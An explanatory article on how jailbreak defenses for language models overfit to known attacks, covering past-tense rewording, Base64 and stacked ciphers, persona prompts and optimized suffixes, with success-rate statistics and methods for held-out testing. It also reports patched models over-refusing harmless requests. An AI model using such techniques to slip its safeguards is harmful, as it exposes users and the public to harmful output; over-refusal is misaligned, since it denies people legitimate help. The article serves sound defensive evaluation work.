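# Overfitting safety defenses to known attacks: how to tell a narrow patch from broad robustness

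## What it means for a safety defense to overfit

A safety defense for a language model overfits when it stops the attacks its developers knew about while building it but works much less well against other attacks with the same aim. Typically, someone publishes a way to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse, the developer trains the model on examples of the trick, and the measured rate of harmful answers falls. The lower rate alone doesn't show whether the model now recognizes harmful requests better however people phrase them, or recognizes only that one trick.

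### The defenses and the attacks

A developer first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, which gives the model its general abilities, and then fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It may give the model refusals to imitate or reward the answers that human raters prefer. Nobody can write down every phrasing of every harmful request, so refusal training depends on the model generalizing from a few examples of each kind of harm, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* Too much generalization produces over-refusal, where the model also declines harmless requests.

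A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Prompt Guard, is a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs, outputs or both. Developers can replace it without retraining the main model, so it is a convenient place for a quick fix. But it can have the same blind spots as the main model. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, the input filters blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense and 27% in the past tense.

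A jailbreak changes the form of a harmful request, but not its goal, so that a safety-trained model answers it instead of refusing. Jailbreaks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family. Examples of these mechanisms are encoding the request, changing its tense, adding an optimized suffix of odd characters, and spreading the request over several turns of conversation. Each family has variants, such as Morse code and the Caesar cipher in the encoding family. A patch is a change a developer makes to a model or its filters in response to one observed attack.

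In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) attributes the weakness to AI agents' inability to tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. Developers often respond with a detector, a guard model trained on known injections, which can overfit just as refusal training can.

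### Why an ordinary test split misses the problem

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold more widely, so it does better on those examples than on new ones. The standard check is to set some of the data aside before training and test the model on it. This works as long as future cases resemble the data the developer collected, but attackers have a strong incentive to produce cases that don't.

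Take a fix for past-tense requests. Many models that refuse a harmful question will answer when the attacker asks how people did the thing in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on past-tense versions of 50 others, and found that they could bring the attack's success down to zero. By the usual standard this is a clean experiment, since no test request appeared in training. But every test prompt used the technique that every training prompt used. The split separated requests from one another and left the technique the same on both sides. (The two researchers claim only that one can defend "specifically against past-tense reformulations", which is what the experiment supports.)

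Fomin measured how much a split of this kind can inflate a detector's score. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. On unseen samples from the collections used in training, the AUC was 0.997. When he left out one whole collection at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of wrongly ranked pairs rose almost thirtyfold, from 0.3% to 8.8%. This is partly because several collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognizing the collection's formatting rather than what makes a prompt an attack.

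### Mismatched generalization

Safety training doesn't generalize as well as a model's other skills. The standard explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls the problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training does, so a model ends up with many abilities that its safety training never covered. An attacker who phrases a request so that it relies on one of those abilities gets a competent answer instead of a refusal.

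Their clearest example is Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it in pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but the refusal examples used in safety training probably don't include it, though outsiders cannot inspect the data to check. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand Base64 requests, so the attack failed on it. GPT-4 could read them, and in one version of the attack it gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 requests. These 2023 figures are dated, but the mechanism does not depend on them, because a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also describe a second failure, competing objectives, in which the attacker exploits conflicts between the model's training to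 be helpful and its training to be safe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, describes mismatched generalization in terms of overfitting, since safety training uses limited data and easily overfits to the patterns in it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also count the past-tense gap as an example of this, which is a little surprising because changing the tense alters a request far less than a cipher does. Refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages, even though a change of language might seem bigger than a change of tense. They suggest that models represent the same content similarly across languages but differently across tenses, though their experiments do not test this directly. If something like this is true, a developer's sense of which attacks are similar is a poor guide to what a patch covers, and developers can find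 out only by testing.

### Five levels of evidence

Tests of a fix vary in how much they differ from the examples used to make it. The table sorts these tests into five levels, using the past-tense fix to illustrate them.

| Level | What the test uses | For a past-tense fix | What success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompts trained on | The same past-tense prompts again | The training took effect |
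| 2 | New requests, same technique | Past-tense versions of requests absent from training | The fix covers this technique across topics |
| 3 | New variants | The future tense, for instance | The fix covers the family beyond its published form |
| 4 | Held-out families | Ciphers, role play or suffixes that played no part in building or tuning the fix | The fix helps against other known kinds of attack |
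| 5 | Adaptive attacks | Attacks that someone designs or optimizes against the finished model | The defense withstands an informed opponent, up to the effort spent |

Developers can easily mistake level 1 for level 2. If a team paraphrases one attack fifty times and splits the results at random, near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, avoids this by keeping all paraphrases and disguised versions of a source example on the same side of the split. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) documents a worse case, a released detector whose published training data overlaps with the benchmark cited in its favor. The opposite mistake is to vary everything in the test prompts except the request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that a public set of suffix attacks repeated essentially one harmful request with different suffixes, so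 it introduced a set of 850 different requests under the same attack construction, which properly tests level 2 but nothing beyond it.

The border between levels 3 and 4 depends on how one groups attacks into families. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts jailbreaks into seven types by their main mechanism and puts cipher attacks and foreign-language attacks in the same type. A developer who patched a cipher and then tested on translated requests could call the result level 4 by a narrow definition of a family, but level 3 by the survey's. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the families were, whether the developer defined them before seeing the results, and how the model did on them before the patch. If the model already resisted those attacks, the results don't show what the patch added.

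Levels 4 and 5 both test a defense on attacks it did not train on, but only level 5 uses attacks aimed at that particular defense. The prompts in a held-out family at level 4 usually make up a static test, a fixed set written without reference to the defense. An adaptive attacker at level 5 starts from the finished defense, looks for what it misses and keeps adjusting until something works or the budget runs out. A defense can do well at level 4 and badly at level 5. Fomin makes the same distinction in his own results, where leaving out whole datasets measures performance under a shift in the kind of input, while adaptive attacks measure resistance to an adversary.

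In an early case, a model's results differed sharply between levels. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and Wei and colleagues report a 0% success rate for role-play attacks on it, including some that worked on GPT-4. Yet for each of their 32 test requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried succeeded. They call this test adaptive because the attacker may choose a different attack for each request. However, the attacks came from a fixed list and no one had to optimize them against the model, so the test is closer to level 4 than to level 5.

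### Attack success rate, and why the number of attempts matters

At every level, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). With k attempts allowed, it is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt gets a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests (the attacker's goals) rather than individual attacks. If an attacker fails nineteen times and succeeds once, that request counts as a full success.

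Suppose that every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so

ASR at k attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attack success rate (ASR) is 1% with one attempt, 18% with twenty and about 60% with ninety, even though the model is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and a rival 31% on the same model. The first attack was allowed 392 sampled answers per request and the second only one. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger.

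Real curves flatten earlier than the formula predicts. The past-tense attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of requests at the first attempt and on 88% after twenty, with little gain after about the tenth. With p = 0.57, the formula predicts an ASR above 98% by the fifth attempt. The gap arises because requests differ in difficulty. If the attack works 95% of the time on 60 out of 100 requests and never works on the other 40, the first attempt succeeds on 57 requests on average, but the ASR can never exceed 60%. More generally, for a given average success rate on the first attempt, any spread in difficulty lowers the later part of the curve.

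Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* using jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests. Each individual request followed the formula, but for most models the average across requests rose far more slowly because a small group of requests was very resistant. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since every request succeeded within the sampling budget, and its average rose quickly. A flattening curve therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe on the remaining requests, since some of them may only need many more attempts.

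Nobody can convert an attack success rate at one number of attempts (k) into a rate at another without knowing how success rates vary across targets. Help Net Security, in *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, reports a success rate of about 50% for prompt injections when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from roughly 7%, if all targets are equally hard, to 50%, if attacks always succeed on half the targets and never on the rest.

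The judge, meaning the model, rule or person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, can change the figure even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and scored the answers in several ways. A rule that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes they inspected had only translated the request back into English. Comparing results before and after a patch requires the same k and the same judge, or the apparent improvement may come from the measurement.

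### Why a narrow patch can still be worth having

Finding a jailbreak may take skill, but once it is published anyone can copy it, so a patch that reaches only level 2 still blocks the attack that most people would try. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested suffixes optimized against the open model Vicuna, taken unchanged from an earlier benchmark. The suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 1% to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was still vulnerable to the past-tense attack, but an attacker with only the old suffixes would rarely have succeeded.

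A patch also need not be the only defense. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. A narrow patch can be a reasonable part of this combination, as long as nobody counts it as protection against attacks it was never tested on. Once developers have trained against an attack, the score on that attack becomes a worse guide to general safety, an instance of Goodhart's law.

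The benefit has to be weighed against over-refusal. Wei and colleagues noticed that Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request in one of the role-play formats. That suggests training had taught the model to react to the format as much as to the harm, so people who wanted role play for innocent reasons were refused by a defense that attackers could get around by switching to a different family of attacks.

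## How a published gap gets patched: past-tense and cipher attacks

The past-tense attack is unusually well documented because Andriushchenko and Flammarion published the gap and a fix for it in the same paper. The models they tested in 2024 are now old, but they described their experiments in enough detail that we can still work out what the fix achieved and what they didn't test.

### The past-tense attack

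They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten kinds of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. Each target model received up to 20 rewrites of each request. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based judge each scored the answers. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the ten models.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
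|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

For GPT-4o, the rule-based check gave 73%, which falls between the other two judges' results. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain by about 20 points, but it isn't small under any of the three judges.

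The 88% success rate allows 20 attempts per request, so some of the rise from 1% could come from repeated attempts rather than the past tense. Probably little of it does, because the first rewrite alone succeeded on 57% of requests. And when *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sent the same benchmark's 100 requests to GPT-4o unchanged, up to 36 times each, only 8% ever got a harmful answer. It used a different judge, so the comparison is rough.

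For most models, the past-tense attack worked nearly every time on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, but less often on requests for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that the latter requests contain more telltale words, which trigger a refusal in any tense. If they are right, the models' refusals depended partly on vocabulary.

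Rewriting requests in the future tense worked less well, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it hardly worked at all. The two researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Their experiments don't separate these explanations, which call for different patches. If the data has too few harmful requests about the past, adding more is enough. If the model has learned that questions about history are usually harmless, which is true, a patch has to make it refuse the harmful ones without also refusing the rest.

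OpenAI had trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies before answering, but the attack still reached 78% on o1-preview and 84% on o1-mini. Summaries of the models' reasoning flagged that a request might be harmful, yet the models often answered anyway because the question was historical. But the answers were less useful to an attacker than those of earlier models. Some, for instance, gave generic advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself. The 78% therefore overstates the practical harm, and the Llama-3 judge's 50% may be closer.

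### Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals

To patch the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations from a public dataset so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests, again allowing 20 attempts, and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

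| Share of refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense ASR (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Every mix has the same number of refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changes. So when the model refused more harmless requests, it was because it had seen fewer ordinary conversations, not more refusals. With the 5% mix, the attack never succeeded in the tests, but the model refused about one in five harmless requests, up from one in thirty. With the 2% mix, over-refusal barely changed, but the attack still worked on a quarter of requests. The two researchers expect more data to improve this trade-off, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

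Zero successes on 50 requests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the attack can still succeed on a share p of requests like these. The chance of seeing no success among 50 of them is then

(1 - p)^50,

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 5.8%. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, at 20 attempts per request. It also means that nobody should read anything into the difference between 0% for the 5% mix and 2% for the 10% mix, which is a single request.

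A smaller problem is that the 74% starting figure comes from the earlier run on all 100 requests, not from the 50 in the test. The Llama-3 judge's starting figure of 47% can't come from those 50 either, since it would mean 23.5 requests. The mismatch doesn't matter here because the fall from 74% to 0% is so large, but a developer who claims a fall from 12% to 7% should measure both on the same requests.

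All of this is level 2 evidence. The two researchers didn't test the fine-tuned model against any other attack family, or against the future tense. The future-tense attack would have been an easy level 3 test, since they had already built it, and it had worked on 25% of requests to the original GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The recipe is also less reliable than results from one model suggest. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on past-tense refusals in similar proportions. When refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell from 38% to 0% on Gemma-2 9B, but only from 42% to 21% on Llama-3.1 8B and from 51% to 47% on Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped from 72% to 43%. A 30% share cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 8% on all four models, but it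 also made them refuse 80% to 98% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Park and colleagues then tried a more precise approach, looking for attention heads (small components that move information between positions in the text) that were active when a past-tense request got a harmful answer but not when it failed. Switching these heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for randomly chosen heads, so they contribute to the problem but are far from its only cause. Next, the researchers trained a scaling factor to dampen the heads, fine-tuned the model on refusals with the dampening in place, and then removed the dampening. This cut past-tense successes on Llama-3.1 8B from 42% to 8%.

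They also report that the success rate of optimized suffixes on this model fell from 15% to 1%, and that of another attack, LogiBreak, from 30% to 13%. After the same repair, the model also refused 67% of harmless prompts, up from 29%. A model that refuses more prompts of every kind will do better against nearly any attack, so lower success rates for other attacks can't show that it recognizes harm better unless over-refusal stays about the same.

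### Does the past tense still work?

No one seems to have publicly retested the attack on the frontier text models of 2026. It has been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against it and may well have done so. Without a retest, outsiders can't tell whether the gap is closed, or whether closing it also helped against similar attacks.

The closest evidence on text models comes from Park and colleagues, whose starting figures show success rates between 28% and 51% on four open-weight models from 2024. Even these are hard to compare with the original study. Both studies tested Gemma-2 9B on the same benchmark with 20 rewrites per request, but the success rate was 74% in the original, judged by GPT-4, and 38% in the retest, judged by GPT-4.1. Most of the drop may come from the change of judge or from differences in the set-up. Either way, a developer could roughly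 halve a reported success rate without changing the model.

A newer preprint, Mukhopadhyay's *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (May 2026), tests past-tense requests on three image generators: Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and the open model Stable Diffusion XL. The attack takes up to eight steps and strengthens the historical framing each time the model refuses. The abstract reports success rates of 83%, 67% and 100%, respectively, but the full results table gives 69%, 56% and 88% at the largest budget. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives an average of 62%, which matches neither set of figures.

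The study has other limits. Its results table omits direct requests, so readers can't see how much the past tense adds. The closest comparison is with the future tense: on GPT-Image-2, simple past-tense rewrites reached 41% and future-tense ones 20%. A single model, GPT-4o, judged all the images, although it agreed well with two human raters on a sample. Stable Diffusion XL barely tests refusal training, because it relies mainly on a filter that checks finished images. Even using the lower figures and excluding that model, the study provides some evidence that historical framing still gets past the safeguards of two commercial image generators. Their filters differ from those of chatbots, so this doesn't establish whether the same is true for text.

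### Traces of earlier patches

The 2024 results also suggest that others had already patched an older attack. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the success rate of the old optimized suffixes fell from 47% to 1%, while the success rate of past-tense requests rose from 47% to 65%, both as judged by Llama-3 70B. A developer who tracked only the suffixes would have concluded that GPT-4o was much safer.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion interpret this as a case where later models are patched against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. That is plausible, but the suffixes were optimized against Vicuna and may simply have stopped transferring to a model as different as GPT-4o. The results fit either explanation, and only OpenAI knows what it trained the model on.

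There is no such doubt about R2D2's training. The HarmBench researchers trained this model specifically against suffixes from GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to search for strings that make it comply. Past-tense requests succeeded on R2D2 98% of the time as judged by GPT-4, the highest figure in the study. The demonstration isn't quite as clean as that figure suggests, because R2D2 was a weak refuser to begin with. It answered 23% of direct requests, far more than any other model in the study. The past-tense figure was also only 56% as judged by Llama-3. The study didn't test Zephyr, the model R2D2 was trained from, so the suffix training may have helped a little against past-tense requests, though clearly not much.

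A more recent sign comes from Luo and Han, who ran 19 attacks on six models. Three well-known prompts that ask the model to play a fixed fictional persona succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests to Vicuna, but on only 0% or 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han guess that developers have trained newer models against these personas. The best attack that disguised a request as another kind of task still succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

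There were five attempts per request for the personas and 36 for the disguises, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. If every attempt had the same chance of working, success rates of 98% and 60% after 36 attempts would correspond to 42% and 12% after five. The true rates after five attempts are probably higher, since requests differ in difficulty.

### Ciphers, and why blocking one leaves the rest

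In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced CipherChat, a method for talking to a model in cipher. A developer can list the tenses of English but not every possible encoding, because an attacker can use any rule for rewriting text as long as the model can work out what the text means.

A developer who wants to block one encoding can add a filter that decodes messages in that scheme before a classifier reads them, or fine-tune the model on refusals of requests in that scheme. The filter doesn't help against other schemes, because it can't decode them. Fine-tuning might help more widely if the model learns to judge what an encoded message means, but the model might equally learn to refuse text that looks a certain way. An attacker can easily switch schemes or apply one on top of another. If the model can read ten schemes, the attacker can try ninety ordered pairs of different schemes. The model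 will fail to decode many of these, but the attacker needs only one that works.

Luo and Han's results illustrate how uneven protection within such a group can be. They tested four attacks that disguise the request, with the same 36 attempts each, and on GPT-4o these scored 98%, 97%, 80% and 0%. MultiJail, the attack that scored 0%, relies on translation and had scored 95% on GPT-3.5. Something in OpenAI's later training evidently blocked it, whether a specific patch or better multilingual training in general, but the other three attacks still worked.

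More capable models can also read more ciphers. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study at Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug-bounty program, government testers and academic papers. Nineteen of them use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. In the transcripts, the researchers found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. A developer who patches every cipher that today's model understands will therefore have new ones to patch after the next upgrade.

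The figure of 19 out of 28 doesn't show how common ciphers are among attackers. The researchers chose the jailbreaks for their range, and most came from experts trying to get past deployed safeguards, where much of the work is hiding text from a classifier. The jailbreaks' results against Anthropic's current classifier are more informative. On 25 harmful biology prompts, most of the 28 almost never got through. Some of the complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they also reduced the model's benchmark performance by about a third.

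### How a model can learn the wrong cue

Fine-tuning adjusts a model until its answers match the training examples, but more than one rule can produce those answers. Suppose every past-tense question in the training set is harmful and paired with a refusal, while every other question is in the present tense and paired with a helpful answer. The model could fit this data by learning to recognize harmful requests even in the past tense, which is what the developer wants. It could fit the data equally well by learning to refuse every past-tense question, because tense alone predicts the refusals.

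A level 2 test cannot distinguish these two rules because every question in it is harmful and in the past tense, so a model following either rule would refuse them all. The rules differ only on harmless past-tense questions, such as how people kept meat before refrigeration, and on harmful questions in some other form.

Real training mixes are less extreme than this. The ordinary conversations that Andriushchenko and Flammarion added presumably include some innocent questions about the past, though the paper doesn't count them. Their over-refusal test wouldn't have caught the problem either, because its harmless requests match the harmful ones in topic rather than in tense. It showed that the patched model refused more often on sensitive topics, but it didn't measure how the model handled questions about history. An easy check would have been to add harmless past-tense questions to the training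 mix as counterexamples, hold others back, and see whether the model still answers those.

The persona attacks look like a case where models learned such a cue. When Luo and Han sent GPT-4o the plain harmful requests, five times each, 7% of them got a harmful answer. With the same number of attempts inside the persona prompts, none did. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 5% for the plain requests and at most 1% with a persona. Personas designed to make harmful answers more likely therefore made them less likely on these models. A model that judged only the underlying request should refuse at about the same rate with or without a persona, so the persona format itself probably triggers the refusal. The numbers are small (seven requests against none on GPT-4o), but all three personas reduced harmful answers on both models.

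Evidence from inside models also suggests that attacks differ in ways that make it easy for a defense to rely on such cues. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and ran the resulting prompts on five open-weight models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed. On new examples of attack methods from the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

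Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Average accuracy on the missing attack was typically below 70%, and probes often scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A score well below 50% means the probe found a feature that predicts success for the attacks it trained on and failure for the new one. The probes carried over better only on a Mistral model with no safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Their probes predict whether an attack will work, not whether a request is harmful, so they don't show directly what a patched model learns. But if most jailbreaks have little in common inside the model, training against one will often teach the model a feature that doesn't help against another.

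*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, October 2026) measures the side effects directly. It collects 400 prompts that drew a harmful answer from an open model, 50 for each of eight models. Each prompt is grouped with 29 similar ones. Nineteen make the same harmful request with different wording, spelling, punctuation or language. Five keep the form of the request but make it harmless, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless question. A good repair would make the model refuse the original and the nineteen harmful versions but still answer the ten harmless ones.

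They tried four repair methods on four small models. All of the methods steer the model's activations without changing its parameters, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning. Before the repair, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful versions and answered at least 97% of the harmless ones. Afterwards, they refused 58% to 96% of the harmful versions but answered between 28% and 96% of the harmless prompts.

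MMLU, the usual check for side effects, would have missed some of this. With one method, CAST, Llama-3.1 8B went from answering 97% of the harmless neighbors to 71%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a tenth of a point. With another, AlphaSteer, the same model mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the form of the harmful request, but rarely refused those that shared only its words. This is the same surface-cue problem, but the cue is sentence structure instead of tense.

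Such damage isn't inevitable. On Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaSteer raised refusals of the harmful versions from 40% to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94% of the harmless prompts, although its MMLU score fell by about five points. But an attacker who can try all twenty harmful versions of a request, counting the original, needs only one to work, and an average of 1.5 per request still got something other than a refusal.

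## Testing a fix on attack families it has not seen

A level 4 test needs attack families that the developers did not use to train the patch, choose settings, or decide when the model was good enough. The tester groups known attacks by mechanism, chooses which groups to hold out, checks for leakage between those groups and the rest, tests the model on every held-out family before and after the patch, and reports each family's results separately. None of these steps is technically hard, but a careless choice at any of them can make a narrow patch look broad.

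### Grouping attacks by mechanism

Attacks are usually listed by the paper that introduced them, so two names don't always mean two mechanisms. *Beyond AUROC* uses twelve attack families. Three are the same persuasive-paraphrase attack written by different language models, and two others, PAIR and TAP, use an attacking model to refine a prompt until it works. That leaves about nine distinct mechanisms. A developer who trained on two of the paraphrase sets and held out the third would be testing at most a new variant, which is level 3.

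Published taxonomies of attacks help, but they serve other purposes. Some of the seven types in the survey by Xu and colleagues describe how the attacker produces a prompt, for instance with another language model, while others describe what the prompt does, such as setting up a persona. These types can overlap, because a language model can easily write a jailbreak that uses a persona. A patch against hand-written personas might therefore do well on machine-written prompts only because those prompts also contain personas. For testing a patch, it is more useful to group attacks by what in the prompt gets past the refusal.

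People will still disagree about whether particular attack families are related. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) follows Xu and colleagues' taxonomy, which separates ciphers from low-resource languages. When it isn't clear whether two families are related, it is safer to merge them, because losing some test data is a smaller problem than inflating the result by splitting related attacks across training and test.

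### Three ways to choose the held-out families

The simplest way to test a patch for a single attack is to train the defense on that attack's family and test it on all the others. If a defense learns from many families at once, the developer has to leave out one family, train on the rest, test on the missing one, and repeat until each family has been left out once. Holding out only new variants of known attacks, as RapidResponseBench does, is a level 3 test.

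Leaving out each attack family in turn makes good use of a small collection and shows which families the defense handles only after training on them. But each round trains a different model, so the scores measure the training method rather than the released model, which has usually been trained on every family. Repeating the training also takes a lot of compute if each round fine-tunes a large model. And the collection contains only known families, so the test can't include kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet.

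Splitting attacks by publication date makes the test more realistic, because a deployed defense has to face attacks that appear after its release. Researchers have used a date cutoff to test training on reusable attack skills. However, a later attack doesn't always use a new mechanism, since a new paper may describe just another cipher. A date split can also make a defense that generalizes well look narrow. People who publish attacks tend to develop them against the latest models, so later attacks may be harder for any defense to stop.

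Attacks from an independent team help because developers who build a patch and also choose its test are likely to think of the same attacks both times, even if they try not to. Outsiders don't share the developers' assumptions, although they may have read the same papers. But an outside team may write prompts much harder than the ones the developer used for comparison, or label requests harmful even though the developer's policy allows them. Its test set is also no longer independent once developers start tuning against it.

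### Leakage between related families

A held-out attack family isn't really unseen if similar attacks stay in the training data. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a small text classifier to detect jailbreaks. It caught 98% of jailbreaks when they split the data at random. When they left one type at a time out of training, it still caught 92% to 100% of that type, which looks like excellent transfer.

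But three of the five types they left out belong to one group, in which the prompt tells the model that it has special privileges or no restrictions. Whenever one of the three was left out, the other two were still in training, and the classifier scored 96% to 100% on the missing type. Hawkins and colleagues attribute these near-perfect scores to the related types. The classifier did worst on appeals to the model's ethics, the type least like the rest, missing 8% of them, compared with about 2% of jailbreaks in the random splits. Some prompts of the left-out type probably also leaked into the training set under the wrong label, because another classifier, with an accuracy of just over 80%, assigned most of the type labels.

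The remedy is to leave out related collections as well, and Fomin measured how this affects detection. Two of his collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plain harmful requests. His classifier detected 71% of such requests when one collection was left out of training and the other was kept, but 45% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in outside material, leaving out related collections lowered detection by only about one point, and for one collection of email injections it raised detection by ten points. Two sets of attacks in the same category may therefore have much or little in common. AdvBench and HarmBench produced similar internal activations in the model, and a tester can check for this similarity beforehand.

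The harmless prompts used for testing can also be too similar to those used for training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a leave-one-family-out test in which a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. All four families try to extract the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model), so the detector may have learned to recognize that shared goal, which would be real transfer. But the harmless prompts were split randomly between training and testing, so the detector could have scored just as well by learning what those prompts look like and flagging everything else.

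*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) avoids this problem. It tests detectors of attacks on AI agents, and whenever it leaves an attack family out of training, it also leaves out harmless sessions from the same machines. The detector then has to classify attacks and harmless sessions that it did not see in training.

### Measuring and reporting each family

The original and patched models should be tested on the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. But using the same judge doesn't make results comparable across attack families. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and examines whether each behaves consistently across families. If a judge can't decode answers written in cipher, for example, the cipher family will look safe both before and after the patch, and the patch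 will seem to have had no effect. The test should also include harmless prompts, because a patched model that refuses more of everything will improve on all the held-out families.

An average over families can hide most of what a developer needs to know. Reš and colleagues built a defense that inserts punctuation into prompts to disrupt attacks. They tested it with 22 attack types on 33 models and had a judge rate about 850,000 responses from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). The mean fell from 6.65 to 4.48. For one cipher attack the median fell from 9 to 2, but for an attack that finds a suffix by random search it fell only from 10 to 8. The overall mean thus depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the test happens to include, as Reš and colleagues point out. (In spite of its size, the test is at level 2. The requests were new, but all 22 attack types had also appeared in training.)

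*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports each detector's worst result alongside its average. In one comparison, MirrorCheck has an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, but it scores 0.92 on one attack and 0.36 on another. It might therefore be useful as a second layer of defense against the first attack, but it is not reliable against the other.

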